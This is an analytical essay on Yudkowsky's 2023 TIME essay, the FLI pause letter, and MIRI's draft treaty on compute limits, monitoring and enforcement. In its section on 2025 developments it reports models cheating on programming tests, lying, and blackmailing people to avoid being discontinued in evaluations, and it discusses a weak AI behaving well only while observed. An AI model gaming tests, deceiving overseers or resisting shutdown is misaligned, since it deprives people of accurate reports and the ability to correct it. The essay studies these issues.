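The case for stopping doesn't require near-certainty, though. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, and Koppel, one of the signatories, thought even a 1% chance of extinction was too much. Yudkowsky's confidence matters more when he compares remedies. If the risk is 10%, an extra year of safety research or a decent inspection regime might remove a good share of it, and a six-month pause could help. If extinction is the default outcome and only a complete solution can prevent it, partial measures are worth very little. His second complaint relies heavily on this reasoning.

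### Only one try

People normally learn to build dangerous things by watching earlier versions fail. With superintelligence, Yudkowsky wrote, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". Rosman, one of the signatories the MIT students interviewed, had a similar worry.

Other critics have mostly built on Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He wrote it before the TIME essay, in response to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. Christiano agrees that humanity has to get alignment right on the first "critical" try. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from failures before that try. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems.

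Carlsmith adds that having only one chance doesn't by itself determine the odds of success. Sipping from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might contain deadly poison, but people do it every day because it almost certainly doesn't. People have also got very complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones.

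Yudkowsky replied in *Irretrievability*, denying that he ever told anyone to learn nothing from weaker AIs. He thinks the issue is whether people can learn *enough* from them, and that the history of engineering is discouraging. The engineers behind NASA's $813 million Mars Observer had experience from earlier probes, good test facilities and an excellent grasp of the physics, but they lost contact with it after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on the ground had fully reproduced eleven months in zero gravity.

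Being able to fix mistakes later doesn't solve the problem either. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth. In 1982, an update meant to maintain the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. Developers who hope to correct a superintelligence after launch would also need the correction mechanism to survive their mistakes.

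Testing an AI poses a further difficulty because the AI can think about its situation. Yudkowsky points out that lending somebody ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, since a dishonest person has every reason to repay the ten. In the same way, a weak AI that reasons correctly will realise that it can't defeat humanity. The weakness that makes it safe to test also gives it a reason to behave well, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what a stronger AI would do.

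This is a good argument against complacency, but readers found a gap in it. In the LessWrong comments on *Irretrievability*, one critic wrote that the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to dangerous ones. The critic didn't think anything in Yudkowsky's post could settle this. Another observed that the claim that alignment *could* be incredibly hard is far less extreme than the position Yudkowsky seems to hold.

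A third challenged one of his examples, the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. Germany invaded through a gap in 1940, and France got no second chance. But Germany also had only one try at that invasion and succeeded.

The critics are right that having only one try makes a failure permanent but does not make it likely. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that he had spent two decades checking whether the problem was hard and had set out his reasons elsewhere. That is a fair reply, but it means that the claim about a single try isn't enough to support the argument. The reason to expect failure has to come from the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI care.

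### What developers learned in 2025

When Yudkowsky wrote the essay, GPT-4 had been out for two weeks and this was mostly an argument about the future. Developers have since gained some experience in finding misbehaviour in their models and training it away.

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* has the most detail. He says he became "pretty nervous" early in 2025, when companies were greatly expanding their use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. One fear was that this training would produce models that deceived people in pursuit of their own goals, and some early results looked bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. In evaluations, most of these early models would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued.

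Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits. Researchers give one AI a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown, and it tries to provoke the model being tested into behaving badly. Another AI judges what happened. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over roughly the same period.

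Anthropic's researchers used simple remedies to stop models from turning against their users in scenarios like the blackmail one. They made some new training examples and prompts, along with artificial data about which behaviour to reward. Leike writes that this kind of misbehaviour then fell to essentially zero and had stayed there as of January 2026.

Trial and error has worked here about as well as Christiano could have hoped. Someone who read in the 2023 TIME essay that alignment was hopelessly far behind might well have expected these problems to get worse as models improved. But this is a company's account of its own products, based on a test in which one AI grades another and which Leike himself calls "very imperfect". If a developer keeps correcting whatever a test detects, the model's remaining faults may be the ones the test misses.

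Other assessments are more mixed. Gleave (2025) concluded in the survey *AI in 2025* that deception and emergent misalignment had become increasingly visible. Barak agrees that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but he doesn't think the improvement has kept up with the higher stakes. Evan Hubinger, one of Leike's colleagues at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but he wrote this in an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

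Leike acknowledges that none of this quite covers the situation Yudkowsky was writing about. He says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once models act in ways that humans can't follow, many current methods will stop working as they do now. Anthropic's team spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise models on difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress.

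The evidence from 2025 should therefore make people more hopeful about AI systems near human level, but it gives much less reason for confidence about the superhuman systems that Yudkowsky's claim is about.

### Where the thirty years come from

Yudkowsky's figure of thirty years was a rough estimate. He wrote in TIME that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to GPT-4, and that making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long". By "safe" he meant only that it wouldn't kill literally everyone.

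There's no obvious reason why the two should take similar lengths of time. For most of those 60 years, researchers had slow computers and little money. Alignment has been a small field, and its pace in 2023 is weak evidence of how fast it could move with more people. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that far fewer people work on the problem than outsiders imagine and that their research isn't on track, but it concludes that the problem is solvable if people make a serious effort. Greenblatt also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try.

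Simple ideas can take a very long time to find, which supports Yudkowsky's position. His example in *AGI Ruin* is the activation function, the formula that each unit in a neural network applies to its input. For decades, most networks used sigmoids, complicated functions that made it hard to train a network with many layers. Researchers eventually switched to max(x, 0), a much simpler function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and it works far better. Yudkowsky fears that the first superintelligence will be full of the alignment equivalent of sigmoids, because nobody will have had time to find the simple methods that work.

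He has never claimed that alignment is impossible, and in the same list he allows that ordinary human scientists might solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. The thirty-year figure in TIME was, if anything, optimistic by his standards.

OpenAI offered a rival estimate within four months. In July 2023, it announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the team's aim of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI about as good as a human at alignment research, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Two and a half years later, Leike, by then at Anthropic, still called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, though he was more optimistic than he had ever been.

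Neither number deserves much trust, since Yudkowsky's came from a loose analogy and OpenAI's was a target. But his objection to the letter holds even on OpenAI's four-year schedule, because six months is only an eighth of that time and the pause would have ended long before the work did. The figure matters much more for his alternative. If alignment takes four years, a long pause with a clear release condition might be enough. If it takes thirty, any halt has to outlast several governments, and an indefinite one seems more reasonable.

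### "There is no plan"

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had proposed a plan for building superintelligence and surviving, but he then described OpenAI's plan, which was to get a future AI to "do our AI alignment homework". He thought hearing this should be enough to make any sensible person panic, so his complaint about OpenAI was really that its plan was terrible. He added that DeepMind had no plan at all.

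The Superalignment team's plan was a more detailed version of the same idea, and Leike still defends it. He argues that people need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust to do it well, but don't have to align a superintelligence directly. Because the AI would be working at a human level in their own field, they could check its work. If humans can solve the problem at all, such an AI could too.

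This looked rather far-fetched in March 2023 but looks much less so now. Leike reports that by the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, reading most of the transcripts and running the audits. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models have passed the brainstorming interview that his team gives job applicants. He expects a series of small improvements to lead from here to a fully automated researcher.

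One reader of his post raised an objection that deserves a better answer than it has had. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistake, with nobody independent to catch it. Every part of research also requires judgement, even choosing which results to plot, so people can't check only the hard parts.

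Yudkowsky objects that the plan requires trusting an AI before anyone has solved the problem of trusting AIs. In *Irretrievability*, he imagines French generals who kidnap a German baby and raise him to answer questions. They hope he will tell them how to beat Germany when he is old enough to know but still too young to think of lying. Yudkowsky is mocking the weakest part of the plan, its reliance on a stage when the AI is already useful and not yet dangerous. Leike thinks developers are approaching that stage, but Yudkowsky doubts that they can count on it.

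Yudkowsky also wrote, "We are not prepared." More than three years after the essay, there is a plan that serious people believe in, but OpenAI, which first announced it, doesn't consider the world ready either. In a later post on the company's website, the writer worries that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, calls for extreme caution, and expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development if the current path continues.

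### From "too little" to no signature

A six-month pause could be useful even if it is too short to solve alignment. FLI mostly wanted the time for companies to coordinate and for governments to begin regulating. Yudkowsky judged the moratorium by whether it would save everyone's life, which FLI had not promised. He would presumably answer that coordination is no use if somebody still builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, however carefully they do it.

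Yudkowsky would have supported a short pause as part of a larger plan. He wrote that if there were a plan for Earth to survive that needed only a six-month moratorium, "I would back that plan," but he didn't believe anyone had one.

The seven steps don't explain why he refused, because people often sign petitions for things that are better than nothing, and he had already said the moratorium was. He also needed a reason to think signing would do harm, which he gave in the passage about his friends' reports. He wrote that people who hear about extinction for the first time and sensibly suggest not building the AI deserve to know how bad the situation is, and "not be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it".

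FLI hadn't told them that. Two days after the essay came out, FLI said in an FAQ that the governance work would take longer than six months, but far fewer people will have read the FAQ than the headlines about the letter.

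## What would his shutdown require?

Near the end of his essay in TIME, Yudkowsky listed "what would actually need to be done". He refers to GPUs, the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, and to GPU clusters, which are large groups of these chips linked together. Few of his demands have a close equivalent in FLI's letter.

| What Yudkowsky demanded | What the letter asked for |
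|---|---|
| An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs | A pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, by "all key actors" |
| No exceptions for governments or militaries | No counterpart. The letter addressed AI laboratories and wanted governments to step in if they didn't act |
| Closure of all large GPU clusters | No counterpart. Laboratories could keep running and improving existing systems |
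| A compute ceiling that moves down over the years | No counterpart. FLI later suggested a compute threshold but gave no number |
| Tracking of every GPU sold | Oversight of large pools of compute |
| International agreements to stop banned work from moving abroad | No counterpart. FLI thought six months too short for other countries to catch up |
| Possibly, an exception for narrow biology models | No need for one, since work up to GPT-4's level could continue |

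He also wanted the countries that joined the agreement to be willing to enforce it by airstrike against a country outside it.

### No country or army left out

Yudkowsky insisted that the shutdown be worldwide because he thought a superintelligence built in one country would kill people in all the others. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he recalls that some people asked his opinion of their proposed national ban on new data centres. He told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, which left him "amazed, awed, and a little humbled".

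MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but did not enforce a halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the current frontier. Nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is, so a partial halt could gain more time than this.

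An exception for armed forces would have undermined the rest of the shutdown. Yudkowsky wrote that if the policy started in the US, China would need to see that the Americans weren't seeking an advantage. It's hard to imagine China believing this while the Pentagon trained larger models than anyone else was allowed to.

Closing the clusters is the most drastic and least clear of his demands. He described them as the places where the most powerful AIs are "refined", which suggests he was thinking of training. But the same kind of chip also runs finished models, so closing every large cluster would presumably have taken ChatGPT offline too.

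With infinite freedom to write laws, he might have made one exception to the shutdown, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the point where they start talking or planning. He would have dropped even this if it complicated matters at all. That makes sense for a ban that has to work between rivals, since somebody would have to check that a supposed biology model wasn't being trained for anything else.

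### Why the ceiling has to fall

A compute ceiling is a legal limit on how much compute anyone may use to train a model. A fixed ceiling would allow stronger models as training methods improve, as would the threshold FLI suggested.

To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the ceiling as fast as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the ceiling after *t* years has to be the starting ceiling divided by *r* to the power *t*.

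Suppose the ceiling starts at 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement describes GPT-4 as the first model whose estimated training compute exceeded that amount. Suppose also that training efficiency triples every year. After five years, training is 3^5 = 243 times more efficient, so the ceiling has to drop to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If governments left it at 10^25, a developer could legally build a model that would have taken about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP five years earlier.

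The result depends heavily on the yearly rate. From the same starting point, the ceiling would have to fall as follows:

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^22 |
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 6 times | 2 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^17 |

Scher and colleagues use a common central estimate, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but nobody knows the rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six times per year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 2.83 times per year, which means that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and the safety report's range also comes from a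 2024 study, probably the same one, so these figures are probably not independent.

Other methods also leave the rate of efficiency progress uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute at different times and finds yearly improvements of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its own capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. With estimates this uncertain, a government could lower the ceiling too slowly and permit the models it meant to prevent, or lower it too fast and ban harmless ones.

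*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured algorithmic progress may result from developers using more compute, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. The compute budgets of notable models were growing about fourfold a year. If a shutdown ended that growth, efficiency might improve more slowly than in the past, and the ceiling on training compute could be lowered more gradually.

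Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A ceiling lowered on a fixed schedule would be far too high right after such a discovery.

As the ceiling falls, the limit must also cover smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Those chips would need twenty years for the original run of 10^25 FLOP, but only a month for the equivalent run of 4 × 10^22 FLOP five years later. If this continued long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could monitor those or should want to.

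### From the essay to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky listed demands without definitions or procedures. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put a similar idea into treaty form that November, with one compute threshold for a moratorium and another for regulation. MIRI's first draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Its drafters admitted that they were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a fuller version, with fifteen articles, in November 2025.

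The US and China would lead the agreement and make up its Executive Council at first, with other countries joining later. The US and China would each have a veto. A technical body under them would run the inspections. In an emergency, it could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

Scher and colleagues propose these limits on training:

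- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must open their code and data to inspectors, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from US and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model unless the technical body grants a special exception.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

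The last limit is there because companies have already released many strong models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody can take those back, but governments can try to stop people from improving the models much.

MIRI's draft would ban training above a limit that is less than a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, so it would forbid training another GPT-4, which FLI's letter would have allowed. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above their limit by mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and to leave some room for efficiency to improve.

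### Registering the chips

An inspector can't detect a breach of a compute limit without knowing where the chips are. The draft therefore covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which MIRI says is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such clusters on its territory, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers.

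Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into a bigger facility. Their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

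Once the chips are in a known place, the inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. The proposed methods include cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power and heat, and rerunning some of the declared work to check that it matches. Another proposal is to limit the speed of the cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections than running one, so a cluster with slow cables could serve existing models but not train large new ones. If none of these methods gives enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

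The weak spot is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The whole Executive Council must agree to each one, so at first the US and China could each block inspections of their own territory. In practice, the two would have to rely on their intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers. The draft promises whistleblowers asylum and protection from reprisals.

### Banning research to hold the ceiling up

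The TIME essay proposed lowering the ceiling on training compute as algorithms improved. MIRI's draft allows for this too, but it is also meant to stop people from finding better algorithms.

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is meant to prevent the capabilities that such runs could produce. At the threefold annual rate, reaching those capabilities would take only 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. Anyone may train below that level without permission, and 16 chips can reach it in a week. To keep up, governments would have to find ever smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues say that locating clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult.

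They would therefore restrict research that significantly improves general-purpose AI or makes it much cheaper to train. The restrictions would also cover methods for training across many scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. If the technical body prohibited a topic outright, nobody could fund, teach or publish work on it. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, could continue.

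To check compliance, US and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI's team estimates that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. The wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences.

They cite as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. Whether this rule is constitutional remains unsettled. They say they are "not excited" about restricting research and recognise that it's normally a bad idea.

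### Softer on chips, harder on ideas

The draft restricts hardware considerably less than the TIME essay does. Companies could keep large clusters running under supervision so that people could keep using existing AI. The technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the main limit. Military data centres would still have to follow the rules, but foreign inspectors might get less access to them.

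Scher and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this flexibility. If a country breaks the agreement while it still has thousands of working chips, other countries may have little time to react. If governments had instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Yudkowsky's original demand to close the clusters would have given other countries more time. The researchers at MIRI gave up some of that safety because they wanted to make the agreement more acceptable and because continued access to chips gives countries a reason to join.

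Yudkowsky's description of the shutdown is now close to that of MIRI, his organisation. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he links to MIRI's draft and summarises it as requiring that all the expensive chips used to make and run large AIs be "collected in a limited number of datacenters, and used only under international supervision". The law he wants would halt progress towards superintelligence at a conservatively drawn line. His summary omits the draft's research restrictions, which makes the proposal sound much less intrusive than it is.

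### What would end the halt?

Yudkowsky's TIME essay doesn't say what would have to be true before anyone restarted a large training run, or who would decide. The halt he called for was indefinite, but not necessarily permanent. His estimate that safety could easily take thirty years implies that he could imagine the halt ending.

MIRI's draft has no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions for lifting its restrictions. Alignment researchers would have a years-long record of solving problems in the field, and there would be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would have strong controls against misuse and would set up a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop AI. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

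These conditions are sensible but vague. The draft leaves the details open and contains no test for any of them. All members would meet every three years to review the agreement, but only the Executive Council could amend it, by consensus, so at first either China or the US could keep the halt going alone.

Yudkowsky has since set a much harder condition for ending a shutdown. In an exchange on Twitter, he wrote that he no longer believed this civilisation would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He argued that it would need to make people more intelligent first, because its academic institutions can't tell real alignment research from bogus work. He and Soares have favoured enhancing human minds, or copying them onto computers, and leaving alignment to the smarter people who result.

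This revision raises a problem for MIRI's conditions for lifting the halt. Waiting for a scientific consensus helps only if scientists can recognise a solution. If Yudkowsky is right that they can't, a consensus might form around a method that doesn't work, and the halt would end in the disaster it was meant to prevent. His view implies that sufficiently enhanced people should judge the work instead, but the draft has no such condition.

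It also makes the halt longer. Even if scientists knew today how to raise intelligence greatly by selecting or editing embryos, the children would need about twenty years to grow up and become researchers. Enthusiasts think editing embryos' genes could already add about 30 IQ points. Sceptics answer that intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, and that improving it through repeated embryo selection would take decades or generations.

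One critic asked Yudkowsky why, if civilisation can't tell good alignment work from bad, he expected policymakers to see that he was right about how hard alignment is. People at MIRI answered that a minister doesn't have to judge whether alignment will take generations. It's enough to see that the problem is unsolved and that experts don't agree on a solution. This is a good reason to start a halt, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to end one.

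Other alignment researchers doubt the pessimism. One argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. Breakthroughs sometimes come from dropping a shared assumption, though a government can't plan when that will happen. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

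### Hidden chips

Critics of a treaty argue that chips are much harder to police than uranium. Enrichment plants give off recognisable heat and vibrations, while a small group of servers gives off nothing a satellite can detect. A determined country might spread its training across tens of thousands of ordinary servers at many sites.

This would be difficult at the scale of today's strongest models. Chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, which is slower between distant sites. Ordinary processors are far slower than AI chips, so the country would need a great many, and somebody would probably notice. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about 1,000.

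They also concede that China has its own emerging supply chain, which makes monitoring TSMC and ASML less effective. Still, a training run the size of GPT-4's looks hard enough to hide that the objection isn't fatal. The objection becomes much stronger if training gets cheap.

### Small teams and existing AIs

A ban on large training runs gives people a reason to look for methods that don't need them. Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed, so a legal ban would slow this research dramatically. That seems right for the field as a whole. But they admit that an effort to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with commonly available hardware. Nobody has a good way to find such a group, and it would have thirty years to succeed if the halt lasted that long.

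AIs that are already running might do some of the research themselves. The draft mainly restricts training and lets people keep using existing models. This was reasonable in August 2025, when it wasn't obvious to the drafters that those models could advance AI research much. But by the end of that year, Claude was writing most of the code for Leike's team. Tadepalli points out that AI companies now report that using their own systems speeds up their research.

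He models what happens when AIs speed up AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. In 49% of his simulations, progress keeps accelerating, which is a reason to doubt that freezing the number of chips would be enough. The 49% figure isn't the probability that a shutdown would fail, because he leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a shutdown would restrict. Inspectors would also have to watch what people ask existing models to do, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. This problem gets worse the longer governments wait.

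### Would the great powers trust each other?

Critics of an AI treaty expect the more cautious countries to stop and the less scrupulous ones to carry on in secret. Countries have broken international commitments before. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned it. In 1994, Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons in return for written assurances from Russia, the US and Britain, but Russia annexed part of the country in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

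MIRI's draft doesn't require much trust. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every monitored training run, and each country would use its own intelligence services to check on the other. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters. It might refuse. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, built a bomb despite sanctions.

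Yudkowsky draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear weapons. The US and the Soviet Union cooperated against proliferation while hating each other, though some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than pessimists had forecast, and even North Korea took about two decades from signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty to its first nuclear test.

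He uses the same history to answer people who say that a ban on superintelligence would need a worldwide tyranny. He writes that, for nearly everyone, a ban on smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips would add very little to the list of things they mustn't do. That's true of most people, but it would do little to reassure a researcher whose job changes would be monitored by foreign inspectors.

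The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on motive. American and Soviet leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war, but a leader who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will win everything has a strong reason to cheat on a shutdown agreement. Yudkowsky replies that nobody wins, because the AI kills its makers too. If leaders came to believe this, they would have little reason to cheat and much more reason to accept inspections. The agreement's prospects therefore depend on persuading governments that superintelligence would cause human extinction, a claim Yudkowsky could not prove in his TIME essay.

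Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. MIRI suggests proceeding in stages, beginning with a joint promise by the US and China not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would start tracking their own chips, then warn each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic, writing two days after his essay appeared that he didn't expect governments to adopt his plan. He said he had spent twenty years looking for other options because he doubted this one was really available.

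## What use of force did he propose, and is it defensible?

Yudkowsky wanted the countries that joined his proposed agreement to enforce it against those that did not. He wrote in TIME that if intelligence suggested a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

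He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He argued that allied countries with nuclear weapons should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

He didn't say how large the cluster would have to be, who would judge the intelligence, or what the allies should try before an airstrike.

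### What he did not propose

Two days later, Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching" the technology. Yudkowsky denied this the same day, in a note that now accompanies reposts of the TIME essay. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. That country would be the one to start any nuclear exchange. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

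His wording supports him, since running a risk of nuclear war is different from starting one. But when he quoted himself in the correction, he left out the half of the sentence that put preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. That half means he considered nuclear war less bad than AI extinction, though it doesn't call for a nuclear first strike either. The Vice headline was therefore much closer to his view than the article was.

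The other common version is that he called for bombing data centres. Futurism used this wording in a headline, which survives in Lifeboat's repost, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*. Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* turned it into a slogan. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky calls it a fabricated quote. He never wrote those words, but an airstrike on a data centre is a bombing, so the paraphrase has some basis. However, it omits the agreement that has to exist first. Without that condition, a reader might imagine somebody driving a truck bomb up to one company's building while all the others keep running, which is the impression Yudkowsky objects to.

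He had already ruled out private violence in another note to the TIME essay on 30 March 2023, the day after it appeared. He thought local rules against new building were wrong, for example, but didn't endorse shooting a city councillor who enforced them.

### Why he put it in writing

In his 30 March note, Yudkowsky defended being frank about force. He wrote that people who defy a law go to jail, and that if they try to escape they'll be shot. He added that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He took from George Orwell the idea that governments win support for brutal policies by describing them in vague language that hides the harm. He wanted to state the harm his own policy could do so that honest opponents could argue it wasn't justified.

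This is a good reason to mention an airstrike, but it does little to justify carrying one out. Most treaties don't depend on armed force. Countries comply because other members might otherwise stop cooperating or impose sanctions. Law ultimately rests on force, but that doesn't settle how much force is justified in enforcing a particular law.

In his note of 31 March, Yudkowsky also argued that countries should make clear beforehand what they will go to war over, and he blamed both world wars on a lack of such clarity. Suppose Britain, the US and China come to believe that a large GPU cluster could kill everyone, and Russia starts building one. Russia promises to answer any conventional attack with nuclear weapons, expecting the allies to back down. If the allies are going to strike anyway, everyone is safer if Russia knows this beforehand. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would be true even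 if the allies were wrong about the AI.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he gives the example of Hitler reading Britain's warnings about Poland for himself in 1939 and mistaking diplomatic politeness for weakness. A commenter replied that Hitler had consulted his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who convinced him that the British were bluffing and even had the London embassy send translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If the commenter is right, blunter language might not have helped, because Hitler's mistake was to doubt that Britain would fight. Allies who threatened a data centre would likewise need Russia to believe them as well as understand them.

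The argument for clarity also assumes that governments have decided to strike, so it supports announcing that decision but gives no reason to make it.

That reason comes from Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere. If he's right, any country that stays out of an agreement binding only its members can endanger the rest. He thought a plan that needed every country to join voluntarily was impossible, whereas a coalition of nuclear powers could at least decide to act without Russia. This is by far his strongest argument for force, and it is only as strong as the claim about extinction.

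### Bombing a country that never signed

Yudkowsky accepted that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and he called an alliance that announces strikes on outsiders "extraordinary". He offered one precedent, the 1981 Israeli airstrike that destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He wrote that without that attack, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

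A reader of a reposted copy of the TIME essay didn't accept the precedent. The reader knew of no treaty that authorised force against a non-member unless the non-member attacked first, as under NATO's collective defence. Israel acted alone at Osirak, without a treaty. The reader thought the strike was right, though unlawful under international law, but objected to turning one country's exceptional act into a standing rule. Governments had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without agreeing to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor.

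Osirak is also a poor guide to the danger, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Syria had none either when Israel destroyed a suspected nuclear facility there in 2007. Neither attack led to a full-scale war, which is some evidence that a country can destroy a single dangerous site without starting such a war, but hardly any evidence about what Russia would do.

The policy's lack of limits came up again in April 2026 in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a podcast debate. Liron Shapira, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%, defended the essay against John Alioto, an AI engineer. Alioto complained that Yudkowsky had made no exception for allies or for civilians working in data centres, and hadn't required the coalition to vote before attacking. If France stayed out of the treaty, he said, the members could bomb Paris over a cluster that was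 only streaming video games.

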